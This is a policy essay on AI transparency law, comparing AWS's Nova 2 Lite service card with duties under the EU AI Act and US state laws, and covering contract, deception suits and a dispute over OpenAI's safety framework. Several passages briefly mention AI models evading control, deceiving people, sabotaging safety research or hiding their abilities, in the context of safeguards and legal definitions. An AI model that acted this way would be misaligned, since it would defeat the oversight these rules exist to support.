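Jin and Leslie found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Compulsory display improved hygiene only slightly more than voluntary display did, which suggests that restaurants may mainly have lacked a format that diners recognised. However, Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in cities where display was voluntary may have expected it to become compulsory soon, as it did in most of those cities.

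Later research overturned their most famous finding, that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Officials around the world had cited this figure when they introduced their own grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected far more data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards and was fading when the cards were introduced. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found the same "effect".

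In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019), Jin and Leslie suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, that illness had been falling since 1994, and that the main cause seems to have been a single egg ranch. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is much more convincing. They didn't re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards changed how restaurants and diners behaved still stands.

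Voluntary display did worse in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced optional restaurant grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as expected, but the best A restaurants disclosed less often than weaker A restaurants. They think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need to boast. If so, a diner can't tell whether a missing grade means a restaurant did very well or very badly.

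After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main US chemical trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes with no real penalties for members who ignored them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. This doesn't prove that the programme slowed them down, since companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't capture, but it's hard to argue that the programme was working.

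King and Lenox could make this comparison only because a 1986 law forced plants to report their toxic emissions. Without that law, the public would have had to rely mostly on the industry's own account of its progress. The public is in a similar position with any AI commitment that outsiders lack the data to check.

### The case for leaving disclosure to companies

Companies can act faster than legislatures. AWS published its first service cards more than a year and a half before the EU's AI Act became law. Companies can also experiment, so AWS could choose different measures for reading identity documents and for drafting clinical notes. A compulsory template written in 2022 could easily have required the wrong measurements, and changing a law takes years. Developers also know how they built their models, so they often know best where to look for problems.

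Voluntary schemes have sometimes worked very well. Dranove and Jin describe how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical fittings for a fee, which gave makers of safe products a way to stand out. The insurers had an unusually good reason to want accurate tests, because they paid for fire damage. The bureau grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on electrical goods.

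AI has no close equivalent yet. The companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, which has caused trouble in other industries. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to rate them generously. Dranove and Jin also cite research on vehicle inspectors, who may pass a polluting car because a reputation for easy passes attracts customers. Many local authorities respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. A regulator could similarly test AI auditors, for example by giving them a model with a known fault.

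The advantages of speed, experiment and expertise have limits. Companies can be slow when the news is bad, as the late model cards showed. Experiments are useful only if someone can compare the results, which is difficult when developers organise their documents differently. A developer that knows where its model fails can also use that knowledge to avoid tests that would reveal the failures. Governments could solve part of this without compelling anyone, by providing a standard format as Los Angeles did with its cards. It would then at least be easier to notice when a company left a box empty.

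### The case against relying on mandates

The best-known critics of compulsory disclosure are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who call it a "spectacular failure" (quoted in Ho et al.). In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that people don't read most of what the law makes companies tell them, don't understand much of what they do read, and rarely use it to make better decisions. Nobody has time for all the disclosures, though each may look reasonable on its own. Lawmakers keep adding more because it's an easy way to look as if they are solving a problem.

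The evidence gives them some support. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which nursing home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was "minimal". Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles cards as a good example of simple disclosure, but the cards' health benefits have since turned out to be unproven.

However, the same criticism applies to voluntary documents, since few customers will read one as long as GPT-6 Astra's, whether or not a law required OpenAI to write it. Disclosure can also work when only a few experts read it. Hardly anyone living near a chemical plant reads emissions tables, but King and Lenox did, and their findings are easy to understand. A training-data summary could be useful in the same way if a few lawyers and researchers read it closely.

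Grossman raises a different objection, to laws that require companies to disclose everything important. Under US securities law, a buyer whose investment goes badly can sue over a fact the seller left out, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, and the useful facts get lost. He thinks buyers who want a few specific facts can ask for them. But he accepts that a broad duty has some appeal when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. A six-person letting agency buying an AI model is much closer to the house buyer's position. Grossman also warns readers to treat his policy conclusions with "extreme caution", because his result fails when disclosure is costly.

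Mandates can also change what companies measure. Dranove and Jin report that hospitals may avoid the sickest patients if they have to publish their results, and that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish every finding. An AI company that had to publish all its tests for dangerous capabilities might run fewer of them. A law could prevent this by requiring the tests as well as the results, but regulators would then need much of the expertise that companies now have to decide which tests matter.

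## What does the law require that a service card does not provide?

The EU and California now require companies to disclose some information they had little reason to disclose voluntarily, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. Some of these duties clearly apply to Nova 2 Lite. Others depend on how much computing power Amazon used to train it, which Amazon doesn't publish. Much of the information goes only to regulators or business customers, so the public may learn little from it.

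### The laws and the companies they bind

| Law | Whom it binds | Start date | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ training calculations | As above | European Commission | As above |
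| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and some other AI systems | 2 August 2026, with a delay for some older systems | Mostly national authorities | As above, but the lower figure for small companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | As for Article 50 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | 1 January 2026 | No regulator named | None in the act |
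| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training calculations | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Attorney general | As in New York |

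The last three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits. Connecticut has also adopted a law on frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

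These laws look a lot like the voluntary commitments. California's legislature explained why in the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those close to industry practice had become law. For example, California's lawmakers added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

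The EU's maximum fine for Amazon would be roughly $19 billion, or 3% of its 2024 sales of about $638 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU is unlikely to start near its maximum. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". The office can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw it.

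Congress has considered similar rules, including the Great American AI Act (Goodwin, 2026), but no federal proposal had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Who receives the information

| Law | The public | Companies that use or build on the model | Regulators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Training-data summary | Capabilities, limits, size and data sources | Training methods, test results, computing power and energy use |
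| Article 55 | | | Evaluations of systemic risks, and serious incidents |
| Article 50 | Notices that people are dealing with AI, and markings on its output | | |
| Article 13 | | Instructions for use, including accuracy | |
| AB 2013 | Description of training datasets | | |
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. In Illinois, audit reports | | Safety incidents, and risks from models that a developer uses internally |

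These laws offer almost nothing to the researcher who suspects that Nova 2 Lite misreads Polish complaints. The EU requires Amazon to document its test results for the AI Office, but not to publish them. The state laws make some test results public, but only those about catastrophic risks.

### What Amazon owes under Article 53

Article 53 covers nearly every commercial language model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than about 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Amazon released Nova 2 Lite after 2 August 2025, so the company had to comply from launch, although the Commission couldn't fine it until eight months later. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

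Providers must give most of the required detail to the AI Office, and only if it asks. They have to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, including the results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the number of parameters, the design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin and quantity of the data. It must also include the computing power used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. Amazon therefore has to be ready to give the AI Office several of the facts it withheld from the Stanford index. However, the detail need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which gives a provider some room to argue for less.

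Companies that build their own AI systems on the model are entitled to a shorter set of documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't list test results, computing power or energy use.

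The list is a minimum. The documents must also give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The letting agency in Warsaw could argue that it lacks that understanding if it can't find out how often the filters fail in Polish. Amazon could reply that it has already warned customers about languages outside the fifteen. That warning is reasonable, but the agency still wouldn't know whether the filters fail twice or twenty times as often in Polish.

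The agency's rights also depend on how it gets its software. If the agency builds a complaint sorter on Nova 2 Lite and uses it under its own name, the Act treats the agency as the provider of an AI system, so it can ask Amazon for the documents. If the agency buys a finished sorter from a software company, that company can ask for the documents, but the agency can't. In both cases, Amazon can protect trade secrets and doesn't have to publish what it gives to customers.

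Article 53 also requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors who have opted out of having their work mined for data. The provider must publish the training-data summary, which is the only document under this article that Amazon has to make public. Providers of free and open-source models still have these two duties, but they don't have to prepare the other documents unless their models pose systemic risk.

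### Is Nova 2 Lite large enough for the other rules?

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The incident reports go to the authorities, so a customer can't tell whether Article 55 applies just because a service card doesn't include any.

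A common rule of thumb gives a sense of where the thresholds lie:

*training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

If Amazon trained Nova 2 Lite on 20 trillion tokens, the model would reach the EU threshold at about 83 billion parameters and the American one at about 830 billion. AWS sells Nova 2 Lite as a cheap model, so 830 billion seems very unlikely. A size of 83 billion is more plausible, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can use a lot of computing power.

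The answer could also depend on which computing each law counts. A recital in the EU Act includes computing power used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If Amazon used a much larger model to write training material for Nova 2 Lite, the total could be quite different under the two laws.

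Nova 2 Lite's release date is another reason to doubt that SB 53's reporting duty applies. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Amazon released the model on 2 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Even if the model were above the threshold, Amazon would owe a report only for a substantially modified version deployed since then. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

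Amazon could still be a frontier developer because of a larger model. It would then need a framework and have to report incidents involving its frontier models, but it wouldn't need a transparency report for Nova 2 Lite.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is covered, because SB 53 doesn't make developers publish their training compute or register with the state. New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed. This will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not which of their models are. California's legislature seems to have foreseen the problem. It asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The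 simplest solution would be for developers to publish each model's training compute, or at least whether it is above the threshold.

### What the states require

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no size threshold and almost certainly covers Nova 2 Lite. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) summarizes the existing law: it applies to generative AI released since January 2022, and developers must post the required information before making a system available to Californians. The act lists twelve facts to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

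The act sets no penalty of its own. Prosecutors could try suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. This is a trivial sum for Amazon unless a court counts a very large number of violations.

SB 53 requires much less information about ordinary models than a service card provides, but much more about dangerous ones. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. These could fit on half a page and don't include any test results. The developer can also put the information in a model card or system card, so a service card would probably be acceptable too.

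Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that repeatedly gives tenants bad legal advice falls well outside this definition.

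The deadline is an improvement on the voluntary commitments. Amazon published its evaluations of severe risks for Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier weeks after launch, but for a frontier model released today, it would have to publish at least a summary by launch day. Google's argument that an experimental release doesn't need a card would also be much harder to defend, because under the law, deployment includes making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

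SB 53 also makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks. A developer may still weaken its framework, as Calvin accused Anthropic of doing, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents the law requires, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. By contrast, Amazon usually gave the Stanford researchers no reason when it withheld information.

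Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymized annual summaries of incidents, a duty that National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists as beginning by 1 January 2027.

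SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published no report would break the law without facing a civil penalty. New York and Illinois limit their penalties for missing reports in the same way. This gap matters little while training a frontier model costs more than most small companies can raise.

New York's RAISE Act requires almost the same public report as California's law, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Its framework requirement is slightly more demanding, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),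 an account of the amended act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so the duties may grow. The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York (DLA Piper, 2026), so a company can't avoid it just by training a model elsewhere.

Illinois requires the audit that California dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses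 and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some incentive to be lenient. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer could also pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully.

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so the reporting requirement appears to begin on 1 January 2027, a year before large developers need the frameworks that their reports are supposed to summarize. The act also calls for risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies much easier to compare than today's inconsistent model cards do.

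### Chatbots and high-risk systems

Two other requirements in the EU Act depend on how someone uses a model. Under Article 50, companies that provide chatbots must make sure that people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, as must those that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS says only that customers "should consider" telling people about their use of machine learning, which is weaker than what the law requires for a customer with a chatbot in the EU.

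Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It isn't clear whether the marking requirement applies to Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock, because Article 50 covers AI systems and Amazon is mainly supplying a model. But AWS adds filters and web search to the model, which makes it look more like a system. The public Nova website, where people can chat with Amazon's models directly, is more clearly a system.

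Article 13 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. These systems must come with instructions that explain to deployers how accurate the system is, what could go wrong, how people should oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The EU's "AI omnibus", an amending law adopted in July 2026, delayed these requirements for most such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

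A recruitment company that used Nova 2 Lite to build a CV screener would have to write Article 13 instructions, which Amazon doesn't have to do merely for supplying the general-purpose model. The company couldn't copy accuracy figures from the service card, which has none for this task, so it would have to test its own product. AWS already advises customers to do this, and from December 2027 it will be close to compulsory for such a company.

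### The Nova 2 Lite card against each duty

The table compares the card with the duties that could cover the model, so it leaves out Article 13. "Absent" means only that the information isn't in the card. Amazon may still have complied with the law by giving the information to the AI Office, sending it to customers or publishing it elsewhere. The SB 53 rows also cover New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. They assume that Amazon releases a substantially modified version and that it is above the threshold.

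| What the law requires | Law | Covers Nova 2 Lite? | Nova 2 Lite card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Article 53 | Yes | Met |
| Types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Article 53 | Yes | Met, with more detail in the user guide |
| Release date and method of distribution | Article 53 | Yes | Partly met: AWS names Bedrock, but dates the card and not the release |
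| Architecture and number of parameters | Article 53 | Yes | Partly met: AWS calls the model a transformer but gives no number |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Article 53 | Yes | Partly met: AWS gives broad categories |
| Test results, for the AI Office | Article 53 | Yes | Partly met: three safe-response rates |
| Training compute and energy use, for the AI Office | Article 53 | Yes | Absent |
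| Copyright policy, which need not be public | Article 53 | Yes | Partly met: AWS gives an address for complaints |
| Public training-data summary | Article 53 | Yes | Absent from the card's text, though AIAL reports that Amazon has published one |
| Twelve facts about training data | AB 2013 | Almost certainly | Partly met: AWS mentions licensed data, but not quantities or dates |
| Evaluation of systemic risks, including adversarial tests | Article 55 | Uncertain | Partly met: AWS describes red teaming and gives a one-sentence CBRN conclusion |
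| Reports of serious incidents, for the authorities | Article 55 | Uncertain | Absent |
| Machine-readable marking of generated text | Article 50 | Uncertain | Absent |
| Website, contact, output types, intended uses and restrictions | SB 53 | Probably not | Met |
| Release date and supported languages | SB 53 | Probably not | Partly met: AWS names 15 of more than 200 languages |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | SB 53 | Probably not, and only for large developers | Partly met: one sentence on CBRN, nothing on cyberattacks or loss of control |
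| Role of outside evaluators | SB 53 | Probably not, and only for large developers | Partly met: AWS mentions outside testers in general terms |
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Probably not, and only for large developers | Absent, but Amazon publishes one separately |

The card is most complete on facts that AWS would want to give customers anyway, such as what the model accepts and what it is for. It is least complete on how Amazon built the model. The EU requires providers to document this but, except for information about the training data, does not require them to make it public. Amazon could add the parameter count and a rounded compute figure in two lines, which would give readers a much better idea of which laws apply.

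The entry on languages matters to the agency because AWS doesn't name Polish anywhere in the card. If SB 53 applied and California's attorney general took "the languages supported" literally, AWS would have to list them all, and the agency could at least confirm that Polish was one.

### What AWS provides that no statute requires

None of these laws requires Amazon to publish the three safe-response rates for Nova 2 Lite. The EU requires providers to give test results to the AI Office, and the state laws address catastrophes. The most useful numbers in the card are therefore voluntary, and AWS could remove them at any time.

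The same is true of the worked example about catalogue entries, in which AWS shows a customer how to consider who has a stake in the result. Shoppers want short, plain descriptions, suppliers want their products represented fairly, and the retailer wants a consistent catalogue. AWS then lists the kinds of error that could occur and tells customers to decide how much each one matters in their own case. The letting agency could use the same method to see that a summary that leaves out the smell of gas could get someone killed, while a clumsy reply to a tenant is harmless.

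AWS also gives practical advice that would be hard to write into a law. It recommends turning off extended thinking for simple questions, because customers pay for the extra steps. It suggests keeping a library of prompt templates that have worked. It warns that fine-tuning a model for one job can affect its safety and fairness, and that agents need filters for any uncontrolled material they read. Customers who use web search must show the citations to their own users.

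The EU comes closest to requiring this sort of help. Article 53 covers instructions for integrating a model, and Article 13 will cover human oversight of high-risk systems. But neither obliges Amazon to explain to a retailer how to judge a description of bin bags. Requiring this would probably be a mistake, because a compulsory worked example could easily become standard text that lawyers paste into every card. Safe-response rates are a better candidate for a legal duty, since AWS has already calculated them and every customer could use them.

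### Who remains uncovered

The three state laws bind developers, but AWS also hosts other companies' models. When a customer uses Claude or Llama through Bedrock, any duty to publish a transparency report falls on Anthropic or Meta. None of the three laws requires AWS to explain how its filters or lower-precision storage change another company's model. A customer may therefore have a full report on the model but know little about the service AWS provides.

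The tenant with the broken boiler gets very little from these laws. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes access to public benefits and emergency services, but not a private landlord's complaints queue, so Article 13 doesn't apply. If the agency runs a chatbot, she has a right under Article 50 to know that she is talking to AI, but not if the software only sorts her message and an employee replies. Data-protection law requires the agency to tell her what kinds of company receive her personal details, but usually not that a language model ranked her complaint last.

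## Can a provider be held to what it has published voluntarily?

A provider can be held to a voluntary statement if it writes the statement into a contract, if the statement misleads customers, or if a law obliges the provider to follow its own published policy. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also give the regulator a standard to judge them by. Statements in the same service card can differ in legal status. AWS's promise to cover copyright claims is part of its contract with customers, but its safe-response rates aren't.

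| Route | Who can act | What they have to prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer | The statement is part of the contract, and the provider broke it | Compensation, often capped |
| US deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order to stop, and sometimes money |
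| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A large developer didn't follow its own safety framework, or made misleading statements about it | A civil penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission | The provider broke the AI Act itself | Fines under the Act |

### Contract

To win compensation for breach of contract, a customer has to show that a statement was part of the contract, that AWS broke it, and that this caused a loss. The test results in service cards don't meet the first requirement. The standard AWS Customer Agreement (2026) incorporates the Acceptable Use Policy, Privacy Notice, Site Terms, Service Terms and Trademark Guidelines, but not service cards. It also replaces any other "representations" on the same subject, and under it AWS supplies its services, and any advice or information about them, "as is" and without warranties.

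Adding the results to the contract wouldn't help the letting agency in Warsaw much. AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite gave safe answers to over 98% of a specific set of 6,400 prompts. That report is still true if the model then gives a tenant dangerous advice about a gas leak. The agency would have to show that AWS never got the reported result, but only AWS has the prompts.

The copyright promise is much stronger because AWS repeats it in its Service Terms, updated in May (AWS, 2026). If an author sues the retailer in the card's worked example, claiming that a catalogue entry copies her text, AWS must defend the retailer and pay any final judgment or settlement, without a cap. The retailer must notify AWS promptly, let it run the defence, cooperate, and have kept enough records to show that it qualifies. It loses this protection if it failed to enable the available filters, ignored AWS's instructions,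 or fine-tuned the model in a way that caused the infringement. The promise doesn't cover trademark claims.

The May terms, however, list the covered models by name, and the list includes Nova Lite and Nova 2 Omni but not Nova 2 Lite. AWS states in the card that it covers generally available Nova models, so it presumably counts Nova 2 Lite as a version of Nova Lite. But a lawyer could reply that AWS listed Nova 2 Omni, another second-generation model, separately. A customer with a lot at stake should ask AWS to confirm in writing that it covers Nova 2 Lite, and keep a copy of the terms, because AWS can change them by posting a new version. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes, recorded versions dated 17 and 20 August.

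AWS's main privacy promise is also binding. Under the Customer Agreement, AWS may not use a customer's content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

The card may bind customers more than it binds AWS. The Service Terms require customers to comply with the technical documentation on AWS's documentation site, where AWS also publishes the cards. AWS doesn't specify whether a card counts as technical documentation. If it does, customers have a contractual duty to put human oversight in place for consequential decisions, which the card says they "must" do.

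AWS also holds customers' tests to a higher standard than its own. A customer who publishes a benchmark of an AWS service has to include everything needed to replicate it. AWS's safe-response rates come from proprietary datasets, so they would fail this requirement.

Even if the agency proved a breach, the agreement would normally limit its compensation to what it had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. At €50 a month, that's €600, and the agency would have to sue in Luxembourg to get it. For customers in the EU, the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the agency could claim more if AWS had invented a figure than if it had made a careless mistake. The tenant with the broken boiler can't use the contract, because it gives no rights to outsiders.

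A hospital group or a bank could try to negotiate its own agreement in which the provider promises a minimum safe-response rate on an agreed set of prompts, instead of only describing the system's performance.

### Deception law

AWS's disclaimers don't protect it from regulators, who never agreed to them. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the US. The FTC has to prove that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

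In a recent case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent accurate", but independent tests found a much lower rate, according to Inside Privacy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* says the FTC alleged that the tool had been trained almost entirely on academic writing and did poorly on anything else, which likely explains the lower rate. The final order bars Workado from making claims about accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence" and requires it to keep that evidence, notify affected customers and report to the FTC annually for four years.

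The law protects business customers too, which matters for AWS. The FTC accused Air AI, a startup, of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they could earn with its help. The settlement banned the company and its owners from selling business opportunities and included an $18 million judgment. Because they couldn't pay the full amount, they will pay only $50,000, according to CFO Dive.

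AWS's figure of over 98% resembles Workado's but is much easier to defend, because AWS states how many prompts it used and what kind, and tells customers to run their own tests. The FTC, unlike customers, could demand the underlying records if it doubted the figure.

The statement on CBRN weapons is the most doubtful one in the Nova 2 Lite card, given what outside testers found about radiological attacks, but a deception case over it would probably be weak. AWS wrote only about access to information, and the FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to customers. A retailer looking for a cheap way to write catalogue entries would have bought the model anyway. Deception law, like the market, therefore works best for facts that buyers care about.

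State attorneys general are testing how far these laws reach. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) defines a deceptive act as a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It accuses OpenAI of telling the public that its safety testing of ChatGPT was adequate while weakening safety to make money. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

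Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are separate, but the states share lawyers and much of the text is identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* summarizes the core allegation, which is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). In November, California's attorney general also sued, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

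These are allegations, and it is difficult to prove in court that testing was not "adequate." If OpenAI had stated publicly that it tests every model for at least six weeks, a state could check the dates. Because the dispute is about adequacy, the states will probably need internal records and expert witnesses to show that the testing fell short of what OpenAI led people to expect.

The Florida complaint also shows why a careful system card may not be enough to protect a company. Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT handling complex tasks but don't disclose that it makes mistakes. OpenAI publishes warnings elsewhere, but accurate small print doesn't usually excuse a misleading advertisement, and few people who see an advertisement for ChatGPT will read a system card.

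Investors have some protection too. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, settled a case against Presto Automation, a company that sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. Securities law is much less promising for service cards, because a misstatement has to be important to investors, and the safe-response rate of one cheap model seems very unlikely to affect Amazon's share price.

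### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and those that don't can face a civil penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the framework or suffered harm, which makes the case simpler than one for breach of contract or deception, but someone still has to work out what the developer promised.

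The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

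OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it argued, didn't have that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

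This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI clarified the wording only when it released the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before the release. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who read the documents, didn't think they were ambiguous at all.

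SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about compliance, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could help OpenAI if its reading of the framework was reasonable but wrong. It wouldn't excuse a failure to put the safeguards in place, because it covers only statements.

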